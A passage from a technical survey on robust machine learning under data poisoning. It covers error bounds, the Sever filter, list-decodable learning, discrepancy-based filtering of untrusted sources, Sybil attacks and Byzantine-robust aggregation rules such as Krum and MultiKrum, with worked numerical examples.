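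The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee at 5% corruption. These values hold when the honest examples come independently from one distribution, a rule from a class of finite VC dimension labels them without mistakes, and the dataset is very large. Learners can come within any ε of these values with high probability.

| What the adversary may alter | Fixed classifier | Randomised classifier |
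|---|---|---|
| Examples selected by chance (malicious noise) | α/(1 − α) = 5.3% | Half as much, 2.6% |
| Examples of the adversary's choice (nasty noise) | 2α = 10% | 1.5α = 7.5% |
| The same, if the learner also has a clean sample of unlabelled inputs | 2α = 10% | α = 5% |
| Only the labels of examples of the adversary's choice | 2α = 10% | α = 5% |

The clean sample in the third row needs no labels, so it may be easy to collect. For the reactor, it could be a log of states, with none marked safe or unsafe, from a recorder that the adversary cannot reach. Blanc's method uses this sample to estimate, for each candidate rule, how much of the dataset the adversary must have changed if that rule is true. Labels that contradict the rule count towards the estimate, and so do inputs that are more common in the dataset than in the clean sample. The method then looks for a randomised classifier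 whose error against each candidate is no larger than that candidate's estimate. The adversary changed at most a fraction α of the data, so the estimate for the true rule is at most about α, and so is the classifier's error.

Blanc had no efficient way to find this classifier. Klivans and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time if it can call a routine that returns the best-fitting model in the class. That routine can itself be slow, since finding the best linear classifier is NP-hard in the worst case. They also gave a method for linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs that does not need the routine. Its running time is d raised to a power of the order of 1/ε². This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but far from practical, since the exponent is of the order of 100 at ε = 0.1.

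A lower average error may matter little in a safety-critical system. If rule B is true, the coin-tossing classifier still misses half the dangerous cases in which the pump is off. It would be safer to label any state with contradictory labels dangerous until someone has checked it. Randomness also matters less than the table suggests when no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data. Blanc shows that one can then toss the coin for each input in advance and obtain a fixed classifier with almost the same error.

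Choosing which examples to corrupt can help an adversary far more when the learner's computing time is limited. Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct classes for which this is true even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient methods can learn these classes at some rate of malicious noise, but cannot reach even 51% accuracy at a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise. Similar classes exist for any larger factor. These classes are artificial, and the factor is at most about two for methods that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with opposite labels).

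### From robust means to robust training

The gradient that most training methods follow is an average over the data points, so estimating it from corrupted data is a problem of robust mean estimation. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, used this to turn the filter described earlier into a procedure that works with almost any training method:

1. Fit the model to the current data in the usual way.
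2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. Each point's score is the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. If the scores are small enough in total, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard all points above it, and return to step 1.

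The ordinary fit to the four thermometer readings of 79, 80, 81 and 20 degrees is 65 degrees, where the gradients are −28, −30, −32 and 90. The gradients add up to zero because the fit minimises the total loss, but the false reading has a score of 8,100 while the others have scores of about 800 to 1,000. A random cutoff removes the false reading and, about seven times in eight, nothing else, in which case the next fit is 80 degrees.

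Sever filters only after fitting the model because filtering is slower than a training step, and most filtering steps during training would remove nothing. Its guarantee holds when an adversary replaces a fraction α of the points, provided that, at every parameter setting, the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√α of the true gradient. With probability at least 90%, Sever then stops at a point where no direction reduces the true average loss faster than a rate of order σ√α, apart from the inaccuracy of the fitting method. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters.

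If the average loss is convex, a small slope also means a small excess risk. A convex loss cannot fall by more than its initial slope times the distance travelled, so if any two parameter settings are at most D apart, the excess risk is at most of the order of Dσ√α. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not rule out that training has stopped at a local minimum with high loss. A one-in-ten chance of failure is also too high for most safety-critical uses.

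Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever with linear models on two real datasets and compared it with six alternatives. One did nothing, four each removed points by a different criterion (unusual inputs, large losses, large gradients, or gradients far from the average), and one fitted many random subsamples and kept the best fit.

The first dataset was for drug design and had 3,084 training points with 410 features each. The false points were designed to make the model predict zero for every compound. When they amounted to 10% of the clean data, the mean squared error on new data was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives. Without corruption, it was 1.23. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean points.

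The second dataset consisted of Enron emails, which the model had to classify as spam or legitimate mail. It was trained on 4,137 of them. With 1% false points, the worst of the tested attacks raised Sever's error rate from 3% to 7.3%, while the alternatives had worst-case error rates of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% false points, some attacks raised Sever's error rate to as much as 13.5%. The model had initially classified some of the false points correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero, so the filter could not detect them until other false points were removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error rate on these attacks to at most 7.4%.

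These results are evidence about particular attacks. The tests were also easier than the theorem's setting in one respect, because the adversary could add points but not remove any. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true amount of corruption to decide how many points to remove, and they tuned the models on uncorrupted data. A defender would not know how much of the data was corrupted or which points were uncorrupted.

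Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) improved the guarantee for convex average losses in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*. At every training step, their method robustly estimates the gradient at whichever point on a fixed grid of parameter settings is nearest to the current parameters. The uncorrupted data therefore need to be representative only at the grid points. With n examples and d parameters, the excess risk is of order Dσ(√α + √(d/n)), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the permitted failure rate only through its logarithm, so that rate can be much lower than one in ten.

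The improvement is largest in the amount of data required. Gao and colleagues found a mistake in Sever's sample size and corrected the figure to the order of dL²/(ασ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, where L is the most any honest gradient can differ from the average. If the gradients vary equally in all directions, L is at least σ√d. With 10,000 parameters and 1% corruption, Sever then requires at least on the order of a trillion examples, compared with about a million for the new method. Collecting more data does not remove the term Dσ√α.

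### When most of the data are false

All the methods above need more than half of the data to be uncorrupted, and usually much more than half. If half or more of the data are corrupted, the two-scenario argument shows that no method can reliably give a single accurate answer. A method may still be able to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning.

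The list must have roughly as many entries as there are credible versions of the honest data. Suppose that 10% of the points are honest and the adversary uses the other 90% to make nine imitations of the honest group, each centred somewhere else. Any of the ten groups could be the honest one, so a list that leaves one out fails if that group is honest. The adversary cannot create a hundred such groups, because there is not enough false data to make each as large as the honest group.

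Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of about this length is enough. Let β be the fraction of points that are honest, and suppose that the honest points have variance at most σ² in every direction. Their method returns on the order of 1/β candidate means, one of which is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/β)/β) of the true mean. For β = 10%, this distance is 5.5σ, ignoring the constant. In 10,000 dimensions a typical honest point is 100σ from the mean, so the best candidate is far more accurate than a single honest point. If at least 51% of the data are honest, one candidate is enough.

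The method also works for training models. It first gives every data point its own copy of the parameters and minimises the sum of the losses while keeping all the copies inside one small ellipse. False points can then affect the genuine points' copies only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and any that change it a lot can be detected and removed. If every point's loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, clustering the copies and repeating the procedure produces the list.

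| | Sever (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | Grid method (Gao and colleagues) | List of means (Charikar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | Any points, after inspecting the sample | Any points, after inspecting the sample | All points outside the honest group, after inspecting that group |
| Corruption budget | A small fraction α | A small fraction α | Any fraction 1 − β below 1 |
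| Honest inputs | Convex average loss; gradient variance at most σ²; smooth individual losses and no extreme gradients | Convex and smooth average loss; gradient variance at most σ² | Variance at most σ² in every direction |
| Remaining error | Excess risk of order Dσ√α, with probability at least 90% | Excess risk of order Dσ(√α + √(d/n)), up to logarithms, with any chosen probability below 1 | One of about 1/β candidates within the order of σ√(log(2/β)/β), with high probability |

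The guarantee is weak for some common tasks. Charikar and colleagues note that their bound on the excess risk is essentially uninformative for logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, because a model that gives every case a probability of 50% already meets it. The method also requires solving a very large optimisation problem and, according to Diakonikolas and colleagues, is considerably less accurate than ordinary training when the data are clean.

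### Using a list and a trusted set

A safety-critical system can use the whole list if some action is safe under every candidate. For example, the reactor's controller can open the cooling valve whenever at least one candidate, after allowing for its error, puts the temperature above the limit. But an adversary who supplies most of the data can add a false candidate that puts the temperature above the limit, and so keep the valve open indefinitely. For other decisions, there may be no action that is safe under every candidate. If the correct dose of insulin is 5 units under one candidate and 50 under another, no dose is safe under both, and somebody has to find out which candidate is right.

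Semi-verified learning chooses from the list using a small set of verified points, which must be known for certain to come from the honest distribution. In the example with 10,000 dimensions and 10% honest data, estimating the mean to within 5.5σ from verified points alone would take about 330 of them. With the list obtained from the corrupted dataset, a handful should be enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

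Charikar and colleagues prove that one verified point is enough for models whose loss depends on a weighted sum of the inputs and changes no faster than that sum. The untrusted data first narrow the possible parameters down to the small ellipse, where a single point is far more informative than in the full space. The resulting error bound has a factor of 1/√β in place of √d, which is 3.2 instead of 100 in the example. But if only the variance of the inputs is bounded, cutting the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million multiplies part of the error bound by 100.

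A list of candidate answers can to some extent substitute for trusted data, and vice versa. If a method needs k verified points, one can instead draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and repeat. When a fraction β of the data is honest, all k points are honest with probability about β^k, so around (1/β)^k attempts should produce at least one good answer. With 10% honest data and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 answers, which three verified points would reduce to one.

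The trusted points must come from the distribution in which the model will be used. If they all come from one hospital, the candidate they select may be best for that hospital but wrong for others. The adversary must also not know the trusted points before supplying the false data, because it could then create a false group that matches them. Held-out data from the corrupted dataset cannot replace the trusted points, because the adversary may have prepared that data too. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that the standard method of training several models and testing them on held-out data can fail under nasty noise, because the models and the test data are no longer independent.

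A trusted set must also contain cases on which the candidate models disagree. If two models differ on only 1% of cases, the set needs about 300 randomly drawn cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An engineer who can choose what to test should therefore find a state where the models disagree and establish the correct label there. For the two rules about the pump, one reliable test with the pump off would be enough.

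## Does it help to know which source supplied each data point?

The methods above treat the training data as a single pool in which any record may be false. Often, though, the data come from a few identifiable suppliers. Suppose ten chemical plants run the same type of reactor, and each contributes 10,000 labelled records to train a shared safety model. If an adversary controls two of the plants, 20% of the records may be false, but all the false records come from those two plants, and the records from the other eight are intact.

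Konstantinov and colleagues proved that knowing the source of each data point can remove the error floor that remains with a single pool of data. If the adversary controls fewer than half of the sources, and all honest records come independently from one distribution, the excess risk can go to zero as each source supplies more data.

The theorem covers two kinds of adversary. A fixed-set adversary controls particular sources from the start, such as a hacker who has broken into two of the plants. A flexible-set adversary inspects all ten datasets before choosing which two to replace, and might pick the two plants that recorded the most dangerous states. Both know every honest record and the learning method, and can put anything into the datasets they control.

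### The discrepancy filter

The method compares datasets by how differently they rate the same models. The discrepancy between datasets i and j is the largest difference in average loss that any model h in the class shows between them:

disc(i, j) = max over h of |Lᵢ(h) − Lⱼ(h)|

Here Lᵢ(h) is the average loss of h on dataset i. In the earlier example, rule A labels states with the pump off as safe and rule B labels them as dangerous. If rule B is right and the pump is off 10% of the time, rule A is wrong on about 10% of the records from each honest plant, and rule B is wrong on none. With 10,000 records per plant, the discrepancy between two honest plants is typically about 0.4 percentage points, due to chance. If a corrupted plant reverses its labels for states with the pump off, rule A fits all its records and rule B is wrong on about 10% of them, so the discrepancy between that plant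 and each honest plant is about 10 points.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of datasets.
2. Keep each dataset whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold, set at the largest value that chance is likely to produce between two honest datasets.
3. Train on all the remaining data in the usual way.

Honest datasets are close to one another and in the majority, so with high probability the filter keeps all of them. It may also keep some false ones, but these can do little harm. Let s(m) be the most by which any model's average loss on m honest records is likely to differ from its true average loss. Two honest datasets then differ by at most 2s(m), which is the filter's threshold. A false dataset that passes must be within 2s(m) of an honest one, because there are too few false datasets to make up half of the others. The average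 loss on that honest dataset is within s(m) of the true average loss. So any model's average loss on the false dataset is within 3s(m) of its true average loss, and this limit shrinks as m grows.

False datasets make up at most a fraction α of the training data. If there are k honest sources, the average loss over everything the filter keeps is therefore within s(km) + 3αs(m) of the truth. The chosen model may look better than it is by this amount, and the best model may look worse by the same amount, which gives

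excess risk ≤ 2s(km) + 6αs(m).

For many model classes, s(m) is proportional to 1/√m, so the excess risk is of order 1/√(km) + α/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the error of learning from all the honest data together, and the second is α times the error of learning from one source alone. For the ten plants, k = 8, m = 10,000 and α = 0.2, so the sum is about 0.0035 + 0.002 = 0.0055. An honest plant that used only its own data would have an excess risk of 0.01. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms, and both grow with the square root of the VC dimension.

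Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even if some of the others are malicious. The constants in the bound weaken this conclusion considerably. When they are included, the bound is about 1.9s(m) for the ten plants, compared with 2s(m) for one honest plant alone. It improves to about 1.3s(m) if only one plant is corrupted. If a third or more of the sources are corrupted, the bound is no better than the one for a single honest source, however many sources there are.

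The bound for a flexible-set adversary has α^(1/4) in place of α in the second term. In the example, that raises the total to 0.0102, slightly worse than using one honest plant alone. Konstantinov and colleagues think the fourth root is an artefact of their proof. In both cases, the filter does not need α as an input, as long as α is below one half. If no data are corrupted, the filter learns at the usual rate for all Nm records from N sources.

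*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) applies a similar vote to the joint fine-tuning of language models. A participant stays in the group if its update is compatible with those of a large enough share of the others. The theorem guarantees that the honest group is identified exactly, but only if every dishonest participant differs from every honest one by more than the estimation error. The discrepancy filter does not need this gap because it does not have to identify false sources that do little harm.

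### Limits on any method

Many organisations merge their data before training and so lose this advantage. If the pump is off 25% of the time, the eight honest plants have about 20,000 records with the pump off. The two corrupted plants can fill their 20,000 records with the same state and the opposite label. The merged dataset then looks the same whichever rule is right, and a fixed classifier misclassifies about 25% of new states in one of the two cases. With separate files, the filter would reject both corrupted plants, because no honest plant has the pump off in every record.

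Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges the data first can have an error rate above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1 in 20, however many sources and records there are. For α = 0.2, this error rate is 3.1%. Their proof uses a fixed-set adversary, so confining the adversary to certain sources helps only if the learner keeps the sources separate.

Adding more sources also has a limit. Suppose that a dangerous state occurs once in 100,000 records, and only one honest plant has seen it. The adversary can copy that plant's whole dataset and change only the label on that record. Anyone comparing the two datasets can see that they are nearly identical but can't tell which is the copy. With 1,000 plants, 200 of them corrupted, about 80 honest plants would have seen the state, and the adversary could copy all 80 of their datasets because it controls 200.

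In general, the error rate can exceed α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however many sources there are, where m is the number of records per source. For α = 0.2 and m = 10,000, that threshold is 2.5 errors in a million. This average is small, but the errors fall on rare and possibly dangerous states. With 100 records per source, the threshold rises to 250 in a million.

### Many small sources

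The filter works best when each source has plenty of data, but phones or individual patients may supply only a few records each. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant introduced a model for this case, called learning from untrusted batches. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) describes the model as one where no batch is large enough to learn from alone and an adversary fills a fraction of the batches after seeing the honest ones. The original aim was to estimate a probability distribution, and *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) also applies the model to training binary classifiers.

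If each batch has one record, this is ordinary corruption, and an error of order α is unavoidable. Larger batches help because the average of m honest records varies only by about 1/√m, so a false batch that lies much further out is easy to spot. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) studies distributions over a finite set of values and measures error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and the estimated probability of any event. Its target error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.025 at 20% corruption with 100 records per person, compared with 0.2 with one record each.

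| | Filter, fixed-set adversary (Konstantinov and colleagues) | Filter, flexible-set adversary (Konstantinov and colleagues) | Corrupted batches (*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | All data from sources fixed in advance | All data from sources chosen after inspecting every dataset | All data in some of the batches |
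| Corruption budget | A fraction α of the sources, below 1/2 | A fraction α of the sources, below 1/2 | A fraction α of the batches |
| Honest inputs | Independent draws from one distribution; s(m) of order 1/√m | Independent draws from one distribution; s(m) of order 1/√m | Independent draws from one distribution over finitely many values |
| Remaining error | Excess risk of order 1/√(km) + α/√m, up to logarithms, with high probability | Excess risk of order 1/√(km) + α^(1/4)/√m, up to logarithms, with high probability | Total variation distance of order α√(log(1/α)/m), with high probability, given enough batches |

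With many sources and many parameters, the discrepancy filter is no longer the best choice. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) study filters that score each dataset and keep the datasets with the lowest scores. The discrepancy filter is one of these, since it scores each dataset by how many others are too far from it. They prove that when such a filter is used to estimate the mean of normal data in d dimensions, the adversary can cause an error of order α√(d/m), whereas the best known lower bound on the harm from corruption is only α/√m. As with individual outliers in high dimensions, the false sources can all lie in the same direction at an ordinary distance from the honest ones.

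Suppose that 1,000 sources supply 10,000 records each, with 10,000 coordinates per record, and 20% of the sources are false. Ignoring constants, the false sources can cause an error of 0.2, compared with a random error of 0.03. With only ten sources, the random error would be about 0.3, so the improvement from knowing each record's source would matter much less.

Tian and colleagues avoid the extra factor of √d by treating each source's average gradient as one data point and filtering along the directions of greatest variance, as methods for single datasets do. They use the records within each source to estimate how much its average should vary by chance, so the method does not require the covariance in advance. It runs in polynomial time and nearly reaches the lower bound in a wide range of cases, provided the loss is convex near the optimum and the gradients have thin tails.

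Thin tails reduce the error from corrupted sources even when estimating a single number. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) calculate this error when each source releases only noisy summaries to protect privacy. For normal data, corruption adds an error of order α/√m, which is 0.002 for the ten plants. If the honest data are only assumed to have bounded variance, the added error is of order √(α/m), or 0.0045.

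Ng and colleagues also allow sources of different sizes, which the discrepancy theorem does not. For normally distributed data, they group sources with similar sizes and privacy requirements. They find that the most informative group alone determines the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, so ignoring almost all of the data is sometimes nearly optimal.

### Comparing sources with a trusted dataset

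An earlier method does without an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small reference dataset that the learner trusts, instead of with the other sources. They then choose weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

Σ wᵢ disc(i, reference) + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference data. The second favours spreading the weight over many records. If λ is very large, every record counts equally, and if it is close to zero, the source nearest to the reference data gets all the weight. The sources can compute their own discrepancies or answer queries about gradients, so they need not reveal their records. But a corrupted source could then lie about its discrepancy, unless trusted hardware performs the calculation.

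This method allows any number of corrupted sources, but it assumes a weaker adversary, who can choose the distribution from which a corrupted source draws its records but not the records themselves. The amount of reference data also limits what the comparison can detect. With 100 reference records, chance alone can produce discrepancies of the order of 0.1, so a source with errors in a few per cent of its labels may look no worse than an honest one. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, the method did better than training on all the data or on the reference data alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried.

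The more recent *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, by Zhang, Ke and colleagues, combines a small clean dataset with robust high-dimensional estimation. The method finds the few directions in which the messages vary most and relies on the untrusted messages only in the remaining directions.

### Differences between honest sources and the cost of comparison

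The discrepancy filter assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. It may reject a plant with older pumps even though the plant's records are correct, and raising the threshold to admit that plant also lets false sources deviate further without being rejected. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows honest sources to deviate from the target distribution by a limited amount. Tian and colleagues prove that if the honest sources' gradients typically differ from their average by h, an error of order h√α can remain however much data each source supplies.

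Computing the discrepancies can also be impractical, and Konstantinov and colleagues do not account for this computation. For classifiers with two labels, finding the model on which two datasets disagree most means training on both datasets twice, once with the first dataset's labels reversed and once with the second's. Ten sources make 45 pairs and so require 90 training runs, while a thousand sources require about a million. Each run must also find the best model in the class, because an approximate search can underestimate the discrepancy and let a harmful source through.

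The threshold can also be too high for large models. It grows roughly as √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of records per source. A large neural network can have a VC dimension far above m, and the threshold then exceeds 1, the largest discrepancy possible when the loss counts mistakes. The filter would accept every source, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

### False identities

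*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) points out that when data is kept separate by source, security depends on the fraction of admitted sources that are malicious, not on how much data they send. An adversary may therefore send data under more names. In the example with ten plants, suppose the adversary registers seven more, so that there are nine false plants and eight honest ones. If the nine submit similar datasets, each is close to eight of the 16 others and passes the test. Each honest plant is close to only seven and fails. The filter then discards all the honest data, leaving only false data for training.

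This is called a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested the effect of adding false hospitals to joint training. They divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The false hospitals trained on real records with reversed labels. The model's score was the probability that it ranked a patient who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. When the server took the median of each model parameter, adding five false hospitals to the ten honest ones left the score at 0.88.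 Adding ten reduced it to 0.19, which means the model ranked most such pairs the wrong way round.

A defence that checks for participants that resemble one another too closely withstood false hospitals that sent identical random updates, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But it failed when five false hospitals each added independent noise to their updates. The false hospitals then looked less alike than the honest ones, so the defence gave them all the weight, and the average score fell to 0.46.

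Tertulino and colleagues instead accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from an authority that had checked their licences. This kept out every false hospital and left the score at 0.87, about the same as without an attack, even when 15 false hospitals tried to join the ten honest ones. It did not protect against hospitals with valid credentials. When the two largest reversed their labels, the average score fell to 0.41 with ordinary averaging but stayed at 0.89 with the median. The credentials ensured that each hospital counted only once, and the median limited the damage from the two that reversed their labels. One intruder could still corrupt several licensed hospitals that use the same records software.

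## How can many parties train one model when some may lie?

In federated learning, several parties train one model while each keeps its own data. The hospitals in the experiment by Tertulino and colleagues sent the server changes to the model rather than patient records, and the server combined those changes. This lets hospitals cooperate when privacy rules forbid them to pool their records, but the server cannot inspect the records used to produce a change.

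The basic method is distributed gradient descent. In the version that Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, describe, a server repeats three steps:

1. Send the current model parameters θ to all n participants.
2. Receive from each participant the gradient of the loss on its own data.
3. Average the gradients to get a vector R, and change the parameters to θ − γR, where γ is a small step size.

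Participants often take several steps on their own data before they report the total change in the parameters, because this needs fewer messages.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine participant can control any weighted average that gives each participant some weight. If it knows the other messages, it can choose its own to make the average equal any vector. Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters. Four honest hospitals send the gradients (3, 1), (5, 3), (6, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). If the fifth sends (−20, −8), the average of all five is (0, 0) and training stops.

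The usual defence replaces the average in step 3 with a robust aggregation rule and leaves steps 1 and 2 unchanged. The server must still be honest.

### Aggregation rules

Five rules appear in most of the literature. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the first two, and Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum. The versions of Krum and MultiKrum below come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

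- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Each vector pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is.
- Krum gives every vector a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 1 nearest other vectors, and returns the vector with the lowest score.
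- MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. A common choice is m = n − f.

Krum ignores the most distant vectors because, as Blanchard and colleagues show, picking the vector closest to all the others works against one Byzantine participant but fails against two. One of the two can shift the centre of the group so that the other's vector is picked. Searching for the most compact group of n − f vectors would be safer, but the number of groups grows exponentially, from 4,845 for 20 participants with 4 liars to about 5 × 10^20 for 100 participants with 20. Krum avoids this search because it needs only the distances between pairs of vectors.

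The five hospitals' first coordinates, sorted, are −20, 3, 5, 6 and 6, and their second coordinates are −8, 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the coordinate-wise median is (5, 1). Krum scores each vector by adding its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, which gives (3, 1) a score of 8 + 9 + 13 = 30. The other honest vectors score 14, 18 and 18, and the false one scores 2,113. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score, (5, 3). MultiKrum with m = 4 leaves out only the false vector and returns (5, 2), the average of the honest vectors.

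A less extreme lie can do more harm. If the fifth hospital sends (6, 4), an honest hospital's vector, (3, 1), gets the highest score, so MultiKrum discards it and keeps (6, 4).

| Rule | Result if the fifth vector is (−20, −8) | Error | Result if it is (6, 4) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | 5.4 | (5.2, 2.4) | 0.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (5, 1) | 1.0 | (6, 3) | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean | (4.7, 1.7) | 0.5 | (5.7, 2.3) | 0.7 |
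| Krum | (5, 3) | 1.0 | (6, 3) | 1.4 |
| MultiKrum | (5, 2) | 0 | (5.75, 2.75) | 1.1 |

The plain average is the most accurate rule in the fourth column and by far the worst in the second. The robust rules are never very wrong, but they lose some accuracy whenever honest vectors differ.

### The robustness coefficient

How wrong a rule can be depends on how much the honest vectors differ. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore compare the two. Let S be any group of n − f vectors, and let x̄ be their average. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if κ is the smallest number for which

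‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the vectors in S)

holds for all possible vectors and every such group. Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The inequality must hold for every group of n − f because the server does not know which one is honest. In the example, the honest vectors have an average squared distance of 2.5 from their mean. With the false vector (6, 4), Krum's squared error is 2 and MultiKrum's is 1.125, so the ratios are 0.8 and 0.45. The coefficient is the worst ratio that any set of vectors can produce.

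The coefficient matters because it determines how far training can get. Let g be the average gradient of the honest participants at the current parameters. Allouah and colleagues assume that the honest gradients have an average squared distance of at most G² from g, whatever the parameters are. The error of the aggregate R then satisfies ‖R − g‖² ≤ κG². They also assume that the loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters. With a step size of 1/L, each round lowers the honest participants' average loss by at least

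(‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) / 2L.

Training therefore makes progress as long as the true gradient is longer than the error in the aggregate. After T rounds, the server keeps the parameters at which the aggregate was shortest, and the true gradient there satisfies

‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T,

where Δ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears as training goes on. The first remains, unless the honest participants' gradients are identical.

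As with Sever, a small gradient does not guarantee a good model if the loss is not convex. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) bounds the loss itself for strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. After many rounds, the honest participants' loss is within κG²/μ of its minimum. The proof treats the aggregate as a gradient with limited error, so existing theorems on inexact gradients apply.

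No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that at most f = 4 of n = 20 participants are lying, and that 16 send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their vectors are identical, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0. But the four who sent 1 may be honest, with four liars among the others, and the rule must still return 0 because it receives the same inputs. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25, and the average squared distance of the honest vectors from it is 0.1875. The rule's squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, and 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

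Bareilles and colleagues proved new bounds for Krum and MultiKrum. Krum's coefficient is at most (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), and for even n it is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). For MultiKrum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

(n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²,

and the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) if fewer than a third of the participants are lying. The table gives the values for 20 participants with 4 liars. The last column is the square root of the upper bound, which limits the error as a multiple of the typical distance between an honest vector and the honest average.

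| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most | Largest error, relative to honest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – | – |
| Huber's estimate for vectors (Gaucher and colleagues) | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 (Bareilles and colleagues) | 1.33 | 4.43 | 2.1 |
| Geometric median (Gaucher and colleagues) | 0.33 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Krum (Bareilles and colleagues) | 1.29 | 7.77 | 2.8 |

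The previous bounds for Krum were 0.33 and 8, so most of the improvement is at the lower end. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so there is no proof yet that MultiKrum is better in the worst case with these numbers, although practitioners prefer it. Its advantage should be clearer in larger groups with few liars, because Krum returns a single participant's vector and so cannot average out differences among honest participants. Krum's coefficient is close to 1 or higher even with one liar among a thousand participants.

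Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved an error bound for a nearly identical version of the method. The older bound is a multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors, so one unusual honest participant can make it much weaker.

The proved upper bounds on the coefficients of the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not shrink to zero as the share of liars does. Allouah and colleagues correct this by adding a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself. In the example with the false vector (6, 4), this reduces the median's error from 1.4 to 1.1. In general, it reduces the coefficient to the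 order of f/n, which is the best possible order, as long as f is not close to n/2.

The guarantee can be weak. With MultiKrum's upper bound of 4.43, the theorem guarantees only that the final gradient is no longer than 4.2G. If the honest gradients differ from one another by more than their average length, which can easily happen late in training, the theorem doesn't guarantee any further progress.

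### Geometric guarantees

A guarantee can also specify a region in which the output must lie, whatever the false vectors are. The best-known is the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two of its points. For single numbers, this is the range of the honest values, and the median always lies within it if most participants are honest.

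In d dimensions, a rule can guarantee an output inside the convex hull of the honest vectors only if fewer than n/(d + 1) of the n participants lie. Suppose three participants send vectors at the corners of a triangle, and one of them is lying. The output must lie on the side between the two honest corners, but that could be any of the three sides, and no point lies on all three. With 20 participants and 4 liars, the guarantee is possible only in three dimensions or fewer. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million participants to tolerate a single liar.

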